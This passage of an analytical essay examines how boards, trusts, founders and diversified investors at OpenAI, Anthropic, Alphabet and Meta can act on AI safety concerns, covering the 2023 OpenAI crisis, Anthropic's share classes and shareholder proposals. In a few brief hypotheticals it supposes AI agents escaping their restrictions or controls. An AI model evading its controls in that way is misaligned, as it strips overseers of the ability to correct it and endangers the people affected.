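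The new board had meanwhile hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, WilmerHale attributed the firing to a breakdown of trust between Altman and the directors, not to concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. It found that the directors had the authority to fire Altman but that his conduct did not require it. It also found that they had acted hastily, without a full inquiry and without warning the people most affected. The directors who commissioned the investigation owed their seats to the deal that brought Altman back, and OpenAI did not publish the full report, so outsiders can't check how fairly the summary represents the evidence.

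### Whether the board made a safety case

In Toner and McCauley's reading, a board defending its mission lost to people with money at stake. The directors lost in four days even though they had every legal power they needed. If this is right, a safety team gains little by persuading an independent board, because investors and shareholding employees can reverse its decisions.

Another interpretation is that the board never made a safety case, so it can't have lost one. In its announcement, the board did not name a dangerous model, a missing safeguard or a release it wanted to delay. Shear, who asked about the reasons before accepting the job, wrote that the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. Employees had to choose between a leader they knew and four directors who would not explain their decision.

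The public record fits the second reading better, but a chief executive's honesty is still a safety issue, even when nobody is arguing about a particular model, because directors who receive false information about safety processes can't judge whether those processes work. The directors could have made that argument in November 2023, with examples. They may have kept quiet to protect the executives who had brought them evidence, but their silence left employees to guess at the motive.

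OpenAI's board lacked reliable information, gave no reason that people could evaluate, and lost the support of its staff and investors over one weekend. Because these problems coincided, we can't tell from the crisis which mattered most, or what would have happened if the directors had published test results showing that a model had escaped its restrictions and asked for three months to fix the problem. Some employees would still have sided with Altman, but others had joined OpenAI because they worried about that kind of failure.

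During the crisis, Toner reportedly told executives that destroying the company could be consistent with its mission. The remark alarmed many people, but it follows from the mission's wording, which was to benefit humanity, not to preserve the company. A director would also have to ask whether destroying OpenAI would make anyone safer, and Microsoft's offer to hire the whole staff suggested it would not.

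### What Musk v. OpenAI brought out

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it tens of millions of dollars, sued in 2024, arguing that Altman and others had betrayed the nonprofit's purpose by turning it into a commercial business. Witnesses in the suit had to answer questions about the 2023 crisis under oath.

In pretrial testimony, Sutskever said he had written a 52-page memo for the three outside directors, in which he accused Altman of lying and of setting executives against one another. Much of his evidence came from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer. He also said the directors had rushed the process because they were inexperienced. Former directors testified at the trial that Altman had misled them, Gioino (2026) reports in the Fortune article *Harvard Law*.

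This testimony makes the directors' complaint look more substantial than it did in 2023, but it mostly concerns honesty and management. It also shows how much the outside directors relied on two of Altman's senior colleagues, Murati and Sutskever. Once both had signed the employees' letter, the board had no prominent insider to confirm its account.

A federal jury ruled against Musk on May 18, 2026, and OpenAI kept its new corporate structure. The jurors did not have to decide whether the board had been right to fire Altman, so the verdict does not settle that question. Musk also had a conflict of interest in defending the nonprofit's mission, because he had founded a competing AI company and would gain if OpenAI had trouble raising money.

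### OpenAI's agreements with Delaware and California

OpenAI completed its restructuring in October 2025. Its nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of a new public benefit corporation and the power to appoint every director. Microsoft received about 27%, and employees and other investors held the rest. The new company issued ordinary shares, without the old subsidiary's cap on what investors could earn.

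Investors had no vote that could force OpenAI to restructure. But the Japanese company SoftBank had agreed in 2025 to invest up to $40 billion, and it could provide much less if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year. An investor can influence a board it cannot elect if the company needs the next payment badly enough.

The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is headquartered, oversee charities' assets and could have opposed the plan in court. In return for not opposing it, they obtained commitments about how the new company would make decisions, including the clause that lets its directors consider only the mission on safety and security issues.

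On paper, this clause means that a safety argument doesn't need to be translated for these directors. It can still call for the same action, and it can get stronger as the potential harm gets larger. Whether this holds in practice depends heavily on who enforces the clause.

California's attorney general can go to court over it, Delaware's attorney general retains authority over the nonprofit as a charity, and the foundation can replace the company's directors. Kolter sits on the foundation's board but not on the company's. The agreement with California lets him attend the company's board meetings and see the safety information its directors receive. The outside directors of 2023 had no comparable source of such information apart from the executives.

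Who the directors are may matter more than what powers they hold. Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, told Gioino that Altman had selected the current board and that nearly every foundation director also sits on the company's board. Most of the people who are supposed to correct the company's directors would therefore be correcting themselves. Fried is concerned for investors, and thinks this group is unlikely to do "anything crazy" but that its successors will have as much freedom to hurt the company as the board did in 2023. A safety advocate could accept his facts and worry instead that the present directors are too close to Altman to refuse him anything important.

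The commitments also depend on public officials. Fried said he would not be surprised to see OpenAI go back to the attorneys general and ask them to modify the agreement if the company's structure makes it hard to sell shares at a good price. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026 raises a separate doubt, because a committee with the power to stop a release still needs employees to tell it when it should.

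### Ben & Jerry's and the risk of mission guardians

Fried and Idan Reiter, a Harvard doctoral candidate, examined such arrangements in a 2026 paper, *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*. They call people who can overrule a company's investors to protect its purpose "mission guardians". According to Gioino, they found only three for-profit businesses that had installed them: OpenAI, Anthropic and the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's.

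To buy Ben & Jerry's in 2000, the consumer goods company Unilever agreed that the brand would have independent directors who chose their own successors and could override Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. For two decades the two sides kept their disagreements private. In July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in the Palestinian territories occupied by Israel and would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract. The independent directors took these steps over Unilever's objections.

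Several American states responded by selling almost $1 billion of Unilever investments from their pension funds. Unilever's shares fell 8% in the first week and more than a fifth over six months, cutting its market value by $20 billion to $26 billion. In 2022 Unilever gave the licensee permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories it controlled. The independent directors sued, but a judge refused to block the deal. Unilever later separated its whole ice cream business from the company so that the directors could not impose costs on it again.

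Fried and Reiter conclude that the guardians hurt investors and brought about the result they had tried to prevent. They say the same of OpenAI, where the directors fired Altman, but he ended up still in charge, the directors lost their seats, and several safety-minded researchers left. Their lesson for a safety team would be that an independent board can make things worse by using its power.

The danger is real, but the evidence for the argument is weaker than the figures make it look. The boycott can't explain the whole loss. In the week of the Ben & Jerry's announcement, Unilever also warned that rising costs would squeeze its profits, and its shares fell again six months later when investors learned that it had tried to buy a health-care business for about £50 billion. The paper also treats the firing at OpenAI as an attempt to increase safety, which WilmerHale's findings contradict.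 Finally, outsiders may not be able to see when guardians succeed. If the threat of a veto stopped Unilever from weakening the brand's social commitments between 2000 and 2021, those years count in the arrangement's favour.

Fried said in June 2026 that a supermajority of Anthropic's investors could end the trust that elects most of the board. Gioino calls this power a "kill switch", and it is why Fried considers Anthropic's arrangement the best of the three. Because of it, he expects the trustees to steer the company carefully and back off if investors strongly object.

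For a safety team, that restraint brings back part of the problem that guardians are meant to solve. Trustees who can lose their power in an investor vote have to think about how a precaution will look to investors. But if ending the trust required 75% of the votes, the trustees would need support only from holders of slightly more than a quarter. They could then address their explanation to the most patient shareholders and ignore the rest.

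### Anthropic's five classes of shares

Anthropic created its Long-Term Benefit Trust because it thought being a public benefit corporation was not enough. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that this legal form does not make directors accountable to the public or give them an incentive to weigh the public's interests. The trust has five seats for people with no financial interest in the company, and the trustees choose their successors. Before selling shares to the public in November 2026, Anthropic added separate powers for its founders and its employees.

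| Class | Who holds it | Voting power | Financial stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One vote per share, but no more than 49.9% of the total on general matters | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |
| F | A company owned by seven co-founders | 50.1% on general matters, including the election of three of the seven directors | None |
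| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes the other four directors | None |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | None |

Anthropic told buyers of Class A shares that they generally could not affect any stockholder vote or director election, "regardless of how they vote". Selling more shares doesn't change this, because the single Class F share always carries 50.1% of the votes. A majority of the founders decides how to cast those votes, so four people are enough to control them, as Wise (2026) points out in *Anthropic IPO Live*.

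The trust can elect and replace directors, but it cannot make the company's decisions. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that Anthropic's prospectus explicitly denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy. If the safety team wanted to delay its agent, it would have to persuade executives, the board's safety and risk committee or the full board. If the board refused, the trustees could replace the directors they had elected with others who favoured the delay. That might take weeks, and the company could release the agent in the meantime.

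The trustees should at least learn of some decisions beforehand. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the pseudonymous LessWrong contributor loops (2026) examined the charter in force shortly before the stock market offering, which required Anthropic to notify the trust before certain actions, including the transfer of a sufficiently capable model. But notice of a transfer is different from safety test results, and the trustees still depend on the company for most of what they know.

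The trust has also been slow to use its power. One of its four board seats became empty in May 2026 and, as loops noted, was still empty in early October. The vacancy left the trust without a majority, since it had elected only three of the six remaining directors. Under the charter, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie if he had no conflict of interest.

The trustees' backgrounds are another reason for caution. In October the trust consisted of Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health organisation; Richard Fontaine, a national security expert; Ben Bernanke, a former head of the US central bank; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist. Mowshowitz calls it a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. Experience of running large institutions may help trustees notice when a chief executive is hiding something, but they would need independent technical advice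 to tell whether an agent can get around its controls.

A fifth seat was vacant because Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California judge, had left the trust in August to become an Anthropic executive. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, reported the move without suggesting any impropriety. Still, a trustee who might later want a senior job at the company has a reason not to antagonise its management, even if they own no shares.

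Anthropic gave a trust control of most board seats to make its board more independent, but that control has also allowed an executive to help oversee how the company governs itself. Because of the trust's control, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempts it from the requirement to have an independent nominating committee. Anthropic used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on that committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report.

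### Whether investors can still end the trust

The reported kill switch stems from the trust's original terms. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes three ways to amend them. The trustees could agree a change with the stockholders or, until the trust gained the power to elect most of the board, with the directors. A supermajority of stockholders could also make a change without the trustees' consent, as a "failsafe" against them. The required supermajority would grow over time, as Anthropic's technology became more powerful.

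Critics objected to the failsafe. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, pointed out that investors might be able to abolish the trust as soon as it did something they disliked. Outsiders could not judge this risk because Anthropic had not published the trust agreement or the size of the supermajority. On October 22, 2026, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, still described the trust's terms as undisclosed.

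The charter that loops examined contained no clause allowing stockholders to override the trust. It allowed the trust's shares to be converted into ordinary ones, but only with the consent of the trust and a supermajority of several classes of shares. Any override clause therefore had to be in the unpublished trust agreement.

The stock market offering changed who could overrule the trust. Mowshowitz, who read the prospectus when Anthropic published it four days after the Bilanz article, concluded that the founders can do so if the employees join them. Public investors can't outvote the founders. Fried's description of a switch in investors' hands was fair under the earlier terms, but it doesn't apply to someone who bought shares in November.

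This is good news for a safety team that fears impatient shareholders, but it weakens the trust when it would matter most. The trustees are supposed to restrain Anthropic's management when it takes too much risk, but management can overrule them with the support of its own staff, so employees have the deciding vote. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) had reported in September that the company planned to use employees' shares to break ties on some corporate issues.

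OpenAI's employees effectively had a veto in 2023, although no legal document gave them one. Anthropic has put part of that power into a formal vote, which gives staff more time to hear both sides than a weekend revolt would. A trustee who wanted to survive such a vote would have to persuade engineers that a danger was real, and would probably do better with test results than with an estimate of legal costs. But many employees own Anthropic shares, so the vote would also affect their own savings.

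### Whom the founders answer to

In practice, a safety team at Anthropic mainly has to persuade the founders, who can outvote investors but share their interest in the stock price. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that each founder owns about 240 million Class A shares. At the offer price of $83, that stake is worth about $20 billion. A delay that lowered the share price by 10% would cost each founder $2 billion on paper but would not reduce their votes. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their stake, so they would personally bear about $400 million of the loss, and the rest would reduce their charitable gifts.

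The record of Anthropic's founders gives some support to the claim that they will put the mission first. Anthropic limited access to its Mythos model. It also says it gave up "commercially attractive" image and video products to concentrate on research and safety, according to a Reuters report reprinted in Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* (2026). But giving up video also freed computing power for Claude, so it may have been the better business decision. The founders made these choices themselves, so the choices are evidence of their priorities but don't show whether anyone could stop them.

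Protection from investors can also work against safety. Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta, so he could ignore investors who wanted more caution. For years Meta resisted shareholders who tried to raise children's safety at its annual meetings, and in August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about the issue. Someone who expects Anthropic's founders to be more careful than its shareholders should welcome the founders' 50.1%, but it would also protect the founders if they became less careful.

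If the founders disagree, the decision could return to investors. When a majority of the founders can't agree on how to cast the Class F share, its votes are split in the same proportions as those of the Class A shares. For example, if one founder had left and the other six were divided equally over a safety proposal, public shareholders would largely determine the result. The founders are most likely to disagree on hard questions, so investors could gain influence when the stakes were unusually high.

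The Class F share disappears after 90 days with fewer than three of the seven founders in their joint company. Anthropic's directors will then serve staggered three-year terms, which makes the board slower to replace. The trust has no end date, and Mowshowitz expects it to run Anthropic once enough founders have gone. Its trustees would then have more real power than today's, but nobody can name or assess them yet.

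Many investors seem untroubled by founder control. Lichtenberg cites figures from finance professor Jay Ritter, who found that technology companies with more than one class of shares beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points in their first three years on the market, while companies with a single class trailed them by 2.4 points. Founders of the most promising companies can demand more votes, so the difference doesn't prove that control made the companies better, but it helps explain why investors would pay $83 for a share after Anthropic had warned that its decisions "may conflict with" their financial interests.

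Money remains the investors' main source of influence. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion and its cash before the offering at $131 billion. Even if the company had received all of the $81.3 billion from the share sale, it would have needed almost $590 billion more from future revenue, loans or new shares. The founders can outvote the public shareholders, but they may still have to explain a costly delay to the investors they ask to buy new shares.

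## Investors who own the whole market, and their votes on AI proposals

Many of the investors Anthropic may ask for more money also own shares in the banks, power companies and hospital chains that an AI disaster would damage. Diversified owners, such as pension funds, should therefore want each AI developer to be safer than its own profits require. If so, safety teams have potential allies among the world's largest shareholders.

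The clearest examples of investors who own the whole market are index funds, whose managers buy the shares on a published list, such as the S&P 500, instead of picking the ones they expect to do best. BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street run the biggest index funds.

### The argument from the whole portfolio

According to Condon's *Externalities and the Common Owner* (2021), an owner gains by stopping a company from harming others if the owner's share of the company's lost profit is smaller than its share of the damage avoided elsewhere. Condon imagines BlackRock forcing Chevron and Exxon to cut their emissions by 40%, which lowers their share prices by 20% and costs BlackRock $6.3 billion. Using a standard economic model of climate change, Condon estimates that the cut would spare BlackRock's whole portfolio $9.7 billion of damage, for a net gain of $3.4 billion. Condon calls this an oversimplification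 because it leaves out how oil supply and demand would respond. If other producers pumped the oil instead, much of the benefit would disappear.

Jeffrey Gordon, a law professor at Columbia, reaches a similar conclusion from the theory of investment risk. Investors can protect themselves against trouble at one company by owning many others, but not against "systematic" risk, which affects the whole market. *Systematic Stewardship* (Gordon, 2022) argues that index funds should therefore spend little effort improving individual companies and concentrate on reducing systematic risks, such as climate change and financial or social instability.

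One of Gordon's examples is a large bank whose activist shareholders want it to take bigger risks. Those risks might pay off for someone who owned only the bank. But the crisis of 2007–09 showed that the failure of one such bank can cause losses across a whole portfolio, so an index fund may do better to support cautious managers. An AI developer is more like the bank than like an oil company, because the danger in both cases is a sudden failure that spreads.

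Gordon sees no conflict between investors' interests and society's in lowering systematic risk. Pension trustees who must act only for their members' financial benefit can press for it, because it serves that benefit. Selling every AI share wouldn't protect a fund that still held power companies, which a runaway AI agent might disable.

In the worked example from the first section, a $2 billion measure prevents $10 billion of expected harm a year but saves the AI company's own shareholders at most $0.9 billion. If listed companies as a group would bear $4 trillion of the $10 trillion disaster, cutting its yearly chance by 1 in 1,000 saves the owners of the whole market $4 billion a year, twice the measure's cost. An index fund with 5% of every company would pay $100 million and save $200 million, so it should favour the measure even though the AI company's board would reject it on the business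 case.

This argument also does much better on the scale test than the business case did, because the saving from preventing a disaster grows with the harm until the harm exceeds the value of the whole portfolio. If a worse disaster would cost listed companies $40 trillion, their owners could justify spending ten times as much to prevent it.

But a diversified owner also has more to lose from caution, because it owns the chip makers that supply the AI developer and many of the businesses that use the developer's models. If the safety measure slowed the developer down and cost those companies another $2 billion a year, the owner's gain would disappear.

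### Harm that a portfolio doesn't record

Roberto Tallarita, who rejected stakeholderism with Bebchuk, is also sceptical of this argument. His paper *The Limits of Portfolio Primacy* (2023) tests it on climate change and finds that index funds have only weak reasons to act. One problem is that a portfolio of large companies leaves out small firms and households. In the paper's example, $6 trillion of the harm falls outside listed companies, and a fund manager who cared only about returns would ignore all of it. The fund might even gain if the harm ruined small shops and their customers moved to supermarket chains.

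Portfolios also reflect where large companies earn their money. Tallarita examined BlackRock's 30 largest exchange-traded funds, which held $1.4 trillion in assets. India, Africa, the Middle East and Latin America have 52% of the world's people and 15% of its economic output, but the companies in those funds earned only 8% of their revenue there. An AI-assisted epidemic that killed mainly people in those regions could be a humanitarian catastrophe yet cause BlackRock's clients only a small loss.

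Gordon accepts part of this criticism. He warns that enthusiasts for "universal owners" overlook how unequal share ownership is, and that the people whose money a fund invests have interests apart from their portfolios. Someone with $20,000 in a pension plan, for example, could lose far more than that in a pandemic.

Tallarita's objection about time is powerful for climate change but weaker for AI. Investors discount future money more steeply than most experts think society should. Tallarita considers a fund that owns 1% of the world economy and could prevent $1 trillion of damage in 2150. At a discount rate of 2% a year, the fund should be willing to pay $809 million in 2023 to prevent the damage. At 7%, which is closer to the stock market's rate, it should be willing to pay only $2 million. If the damage were due in five years, the fund should be willing to pay about $9.1 billion at 2%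 and $7.1 billion at 7%. Most of this objection therefore doesn't apply for someone who thinks an AI disaster could happen within a few years.

Fund managers also face a conflict of interest. A large manager runs hundreds of funds, and a measure that helps one can hurt another. Tallarita looked at the 20 index funds with the largest Exxon holdings among those run by the three big managers, and estimated that many would lose money on a climate measure that hurt oil companies but helped the market as a whole. A manager that offers both a broad index fund and a technology fund would have the same problem with AI safety measures, because investors in the technology fund would bear a larger share of the cost.

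Finally, index funds can't press companies whose shares they don't own, and they have little power over companies that somebody else controls. One of the broadest share indexes included 253 oil, gas and coal companies, and those in which insiders owned more than 5% made up two-thirds of the group's value. AI companies are at least as hard to influence. OpenAI has no listed shares, and founders can outvote everyone else at Anthropic, Alphabet and Meta. If the funds persuaded Microsoft or Amazon to slow down and customers moved to OpenAI, the funds would lose money without much reducing the danger.

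Restraining one company could still help indirectly. Gordon notes that people who would rather press oil companies than sell their shares presumably expect a company that accepts limits to support a law imposing them on its competitors. Tallarita fears the opposite effect, that people who trust index funds to solve the problem will be less willing to support laws. In AI, the first effect seems more likely among companies than among voters, few of whom know how their pension fund votes.

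### Directors serve one company

A fund that wants the $2 billion measure still has to persuade directors, who may not accept its reason. *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* tested whether directors must accept such a reason. James McRitchie, a Meta shareholder, accused Meta's directors of making money in ways that harmed the wider economy, for example by keeping teenagers on Instagram despite internal evidence that it worsened some girls' body image. He argued that because most of Meta's public shareholders were diversified, the directors should have considered the effect on those shareholders' other investments. As a compromise, he proposed applying this duty only to companies large enough to affect the whole economy.

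The Delaware Court of Chancery dismissed the suit in April 2024. The judge held that directors serve shareholders as investors in that particular company, a principle so basic that no earlier Delaware decision had needed to state it. A director of an ordinary corporation therefore can't justify the $2 billion measure by what it saves BlackRock on its bank shares.

The judge added that a company could choose a different rule by writing it into its charter. *Compulsion No, Opportunity Yes in the Delaware Law of Externalities* (2024) describes this as a real opportunity for reformers, but acknowledges that the company law of one small state is a limited tool for social goals. Reformers have little room to use it at Meta, because Zuckerberg controls the vote. He held about $67.6 billion of Meta's shares at the time of the suit, so he would gain much less than an index fund from protecting other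 companies.

Large investors who press a company to sacrifice its own profits to protect their whole portfolios may also take a legal risk. Kahan and Rock (2023) argue that such efforts would clash with company law's focus on the single firm and could expose the investors to liability. Gordon (2023) replies that companies already accommodate controlling families that want to keep a business in the family or give relatives senior jobs. Everyone who buys shares in a large public company can find out that diversified funds own most of it, so nobody should be surprised if its directors accommodate those funds too. This is a good answer for companies without a controlling shareholder, but at Alphabet and Meta it would justify deferring to the founders.

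Investors tend to give directors reasons that concern only the company. Condon describes investors who asked fossil fuel companies to disclose their lobbying, arguing that the lobbying could damage the companies' reputations. But Condon notes that lobbying the public doesn't know about can hardly damage a reputation, and that disclosing it would invite criticism. Condon suspects that these investors really wanted to protect their other holdings, and gave a reason that directors were allowed to accept. A director who examines that reason may find it unconvincing and never hear about the investors' concern for their other holdings, which is the better reason.

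### What a shareholder proposal can do

A shareholder proposal is an investor's request, often for a report or a change in policy, that shareholders vote on at a company's annual meeting. Most are advisory, so directors can ignore one even if it wins. The SEC's Rule 14a-8 requires public companies to print qualifying proposals in the voting materials they send to all shareholders (Ballotpedia, *SEC moves to eliminate shareholder proposal rule, shift power to states*). Investors who own enough shares to qualify can therefore reach every other shareholder without paying for their own mailing.

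A proposal can succeed without a vote. A company that dislikes the publicity may agree to part of what the investor wants, and the investor then withdraws the proposal. Condon counts 38 climate proposals withdrawn in 2017 and 39 in 2019, and treats withdrawals as a sign of influence. BlackRock has said that private meetings can achieve more than votes against management. Low vote totals may therefore understate what large investors do, though outsiders can't check what happens in private meetings.

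Proposals on AI have mostly gone to a few technology companies. *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026), by Glass Lewis, a firm that advises investors on how to vote, covers Alphabet, Amazon and Meta. Mishra's *2026 U.S. Proxy Season in Focus* reports figures for the whole American market up to June 30 of each year.

| Average support | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta | 21.4% | 9.8% | 7.6% |
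| AI proposals, whole US market | – | 10.4% | 7.8% |
| All environmental and social proposals, whole US market | 15.5% | 10.6% | 9.7% |

Investors filed 18 AI proposals across the market in the first half of 2026, and 13 reached a vote. None of the environmental and social proposals, including those on AI, won a majority. Mishra thinks support for such proposals has fallen since 2022 partly because more of them tell companies exactly what to do, some companies already disclose more, and some investors fear a political backlash.

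Three of the 2026 proposals had also gone to a vote the year before, and their results changed little. Support for one on the use of outside data went from 9.9% to 10.2% at Meta and from 12.4% to 12.3% at Alphabet, while support for one on Amazon's climate targets fell from 20.1% to 18.4%. Most of the drop in the average from 9.8% to 7.6% therefore probably came from other, less popular proposals, and it doesn't necessarily mean that investors cared less about AI.

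### How founders' votes distort the results

At the 2026 annual meetings, founders held 60.8% of the votes at Meta and 52.9% at Alphabet, although they owned less than 20% of either company's economic value. A proposal that Alphabet's founders opposed could get at most 47.1% of the vote. Dividing a proposal's reported percentage of support by the percentage of votes the founders didn't hold gives a rough estimate of support among other shareholders. The estimates in the table assume that the founders voted against each proposal and that all shares voted.

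| Proposal in 2026 | Company | Reported support | Estimated support without founders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report on how AI and data centers affect emissions targets | Amazon | 18.4% | – |
| | Alphabet | 7.4% | 16% |
| | Meta | 6.9% | 18% |
| Report on the risks of using outside data improperly in AI | Alphabet | 12.3% | 26% |
| | Meta | 10.2% | 26% |
| Make the board's audit committee responsible for AI | Alphabet | 3.7% | 8% |
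| Create a worker-oriented advisory council on AI | Amazon | 0.001% | – |
| Give every share one vote (not an AI proposal) | Alphabet | 31.2% | 66% |
| | Meta | 26.5% | 68% |

Amazon's climate proposal had the best reported result of any AI proposal at the three companies because Amazon has no special class of founder shares. Without the founders' votes, investors appear to have supported the climate request about equally at all three. The data proposal then becomes the most popular, as Glass Lewis also found after adjusting for unequal voting rights.

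Even the adjusted figures show that most diversified owners did not vote for AI proposals. According to *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg*, institutional investors held 75% of Meta's publicly traded shares in 2023. If that was still roughly true in 2026, and every vote for the data proposal came from an institution, about two-thirds of the institutions' shares were not voted for it. The institutions did support an equal vote for every share, so they were willing to oppose Meta's founder on some subjects.

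### Whether the wording made the difference

These votes are too few to show that a safety team should talk about data, then climate, and avoid governance, because the proposals differed in subject, company, sponsor and request as well as wording.

The data and climate proposals asked for reports, while the two governance proposals asked the companies to change who oversees AI. Shareholders may have objected to that change rather than to the word "governance". Glass Lewis believes that investors hesitate to override a board unless the sponsor has identified a clear problem and a sensible solution. It adds that they may have worried about giving Alphabet's audit committee too much work. The climate proposal had another advantage because it asked about emissions targets the companies had already set.

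The data proposal also appealed to the public interest. Its sponsor, the National Legal and Policy Center, asked about risks to the companies' "operations and finances, and to public welfare". Since a single request covered all these risks, nobody can tell whether shareholders were worried about the public, copyright lawsuits, or both.

The sponsor's identity doesn't seem to explain the support. In *2026 Shareholder Proposal Trends*, Patterson, Harrison and Kalb list the center among the groups that criticise corporate diversity and sustainability programmes, and Mishra reports that proposals of that kind averaged about 1.6% support. The data proposal won much more, so it probably attracted investors who usually reject the center's requests. But this comparison can't separate the effect of the proposal's subject from that of its wording. A fair test would put the same request to the same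 shareholders in two wordings.

The topics Glass Lewis and Mishra describe include discrimination, deepfakes, misinformation, privacy, jobs and data centers, but not agents that escape their controls or models that help people make weapons. The record therefore doesn't show how investors would respond to a proposal for a three-month delay, or to one based on a $4 trillion risk to their other shares.

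### Norway's fund and the Alphabet campaign

The largest diversified owner to take a public position in 2026 was Norges Bank Investment Management, which runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund, the biggest in the world. Before Alphabet's annual meeting in June, it announced it would vote for Proposal 11, against management's wishes (Nolan, 2026, *World’s largest sovereign wealth fund backs push for Google oversight*).

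The proposal asked Alphabet to report on how gaps in its oversight could let governments use its products for surveillance, censorship, profiling and targeting. It cited Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion cloud computing contract with the Israeli government. More than 40 investors led by Zevin Asset Management supported the proposal. Together they managed $1.15 trillion but held only about $2.2 billion of Alphabet's shares, or 0.05% of the company.

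Marcela Pinilla of Zevin said investors wanted to know whether Google could see how governments used its technology, and whether it would intervene if it found misuse. A safety team would ask similar questions. Joshua Brockwell of Azzad Asset Management, another coalition member, made a business case. He said students were pledging not to work for Alphabet, which could make it harder for the company to recruit talented people and reduce the value of the investment. A director convinced only by Brockwell's argument might try to improve recruitment without addressing misuse.

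The investors told Nolan the proposal was unlikely to pass, but they hoped the pressure would lead to a meaningful review. It could not pass without the founders, who held 52.9% of the votes. The Norwegian fund's support shows that a very large diversified owner will publicly oppose management over how others use an AI company's products. It is weaker evidence for Gordon's theory, because a fund could support the same report out of concern for human rights or for Alphabet's own profits.

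### Proposals for 2027

On November 30, 2026, SOC Investment Group announced proposals for the 2027 meetings of Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle. SOC asks each company to report the revenue from its AI products and how much revenue it would need to earn a competitive return on its spending. SOC's *Artificial Intelligence* acknowledges that even the leading AI developers see "significant, and perhaps existential, risks to society", but the four proposals concern the risk that AI won't make enough money.

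Investors have good reason to want these figures, since the companies have committed hundreds of billions of dollars to data centers. The effect on safety could go either way. A company that had to admit its AI earned too little might build fewer data centers and slow down, or it might release products sooner to raise revenue. Someone persuaded by these proposals would have no particular reason to support the three-month delay.

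In October, SOC Investment Group also wrote to three of the banks selling Anthropic's shares, urging them to postpone the offering. It warned prospective investors in November, but the sale went ahead.

### The SEC stops refereeing

For decades, a company that wanted to leave out a shareholder proposal could ask the SEC's staff whether they would object. The staff might agree that the proposal interfered in ordinary business decisions. In November 2025, the staff announced that they would largely stop answering such requests for the coming proxy season. Baker Botts' *SEC To Defer To Companies Excluding Most Rule 14a-8 Shareholder Proposals* (2025) described the change as deference to the companies.

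Amazon's record shows the difference staff review had made. In 2025 Amazon tried to exclude twelve proposals. The staff agreed that it could exclude five, the sponsors withdrew three, and the other four went to a vote. In 2026 it tried to exclude seven, and none of those went to a vote. Alphabet tried to exclude only one proposal in each year, and Meta tried to exclude none in 2026, so the change didn't lead every company to block investors' proposals.

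Across the market, investors filed 275 environmental and social proposals in the first half of 2026, down from 482 a year earlier. Mishra thinks the SEC's withdrawal encouraged more private negotiation, but also mentions politics and several years of declining support. According to Patterson and colleagues, many companies preferred to let an unpopular proposal lose rather than fight over it. Some investors sued over exclusions, and in at least one case a federal court ordered the company to include the proposal. A pension fund can afford such a lawsuit more easily than a small investor.

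The Council of Institutional Investors, an association whose members include large pension funds, objected. Its *Letter to the SEC Regarding Rule 14a-8 Proposals* (2026) called the SEC staff a fair arbiter and argued that companies also benefited from the staff's opinions. A company that excludes a proposal without a staff opinion can be less sure of staying out of court.

### The plan to rescind Rule 14a-8

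On September 16, 2026, the SEC went further and proposed to abolish the rule itself. Its *Rescission of Rule 14a-8’s Federal Regulation of Shareholder Proposals* (2026), release 34-106383, would let state law and each company's governing documents determine the role of shareholder proposals. The commission gives its reasons in a fact sheet, *Rescission of Rule 14a-8 and Amendments to Rule 14a-4(c)* (2026). It believes that Congress never gave it the authority to make the rule, that investors now use proposals for purposes the rule was not meant to serve, and that a federal rule has kept states and companies from developing their own.

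Many shareholders don't attend the meeting and authorise management to vote on their behalf. A related SEC change would give management more freedom to use those votes against proposals that an investor raises at the meeting but the company leaves out of its voting materials. Each shareholder could forbid this for their own shares. An investor who wanted to raise AI safety this way would then have to reach other shareholders independently, while management could already hold many of their votes.

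The SEC's supporters can cite the results on AI, where companies spent time and money on a proposal for an advisory council that almost no shareholder wanted. But directors can still learn from a failed proposal. About a quarter of the votes outside the founders' control at both Alphabet and Meta supported a report on AI data, and the boards might not have known that without a vote. The rule has also helped investors with opposing politics, since the National Legal and Policy Center relied on it as much as climate campaigners did.

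The SEC took public comments until November 20, according to Protect Shareholder Voice's *Don’t Let the SEC Silence Shareholders!*. Opponents then turned to Congress. On December 1, McRitchie (2026) published arguments in *Lobby Day* for investors to use when visiting legislators. He is the shareholder who had failed to persuade the Delaware court that Meta's directors should serve diversified owners.

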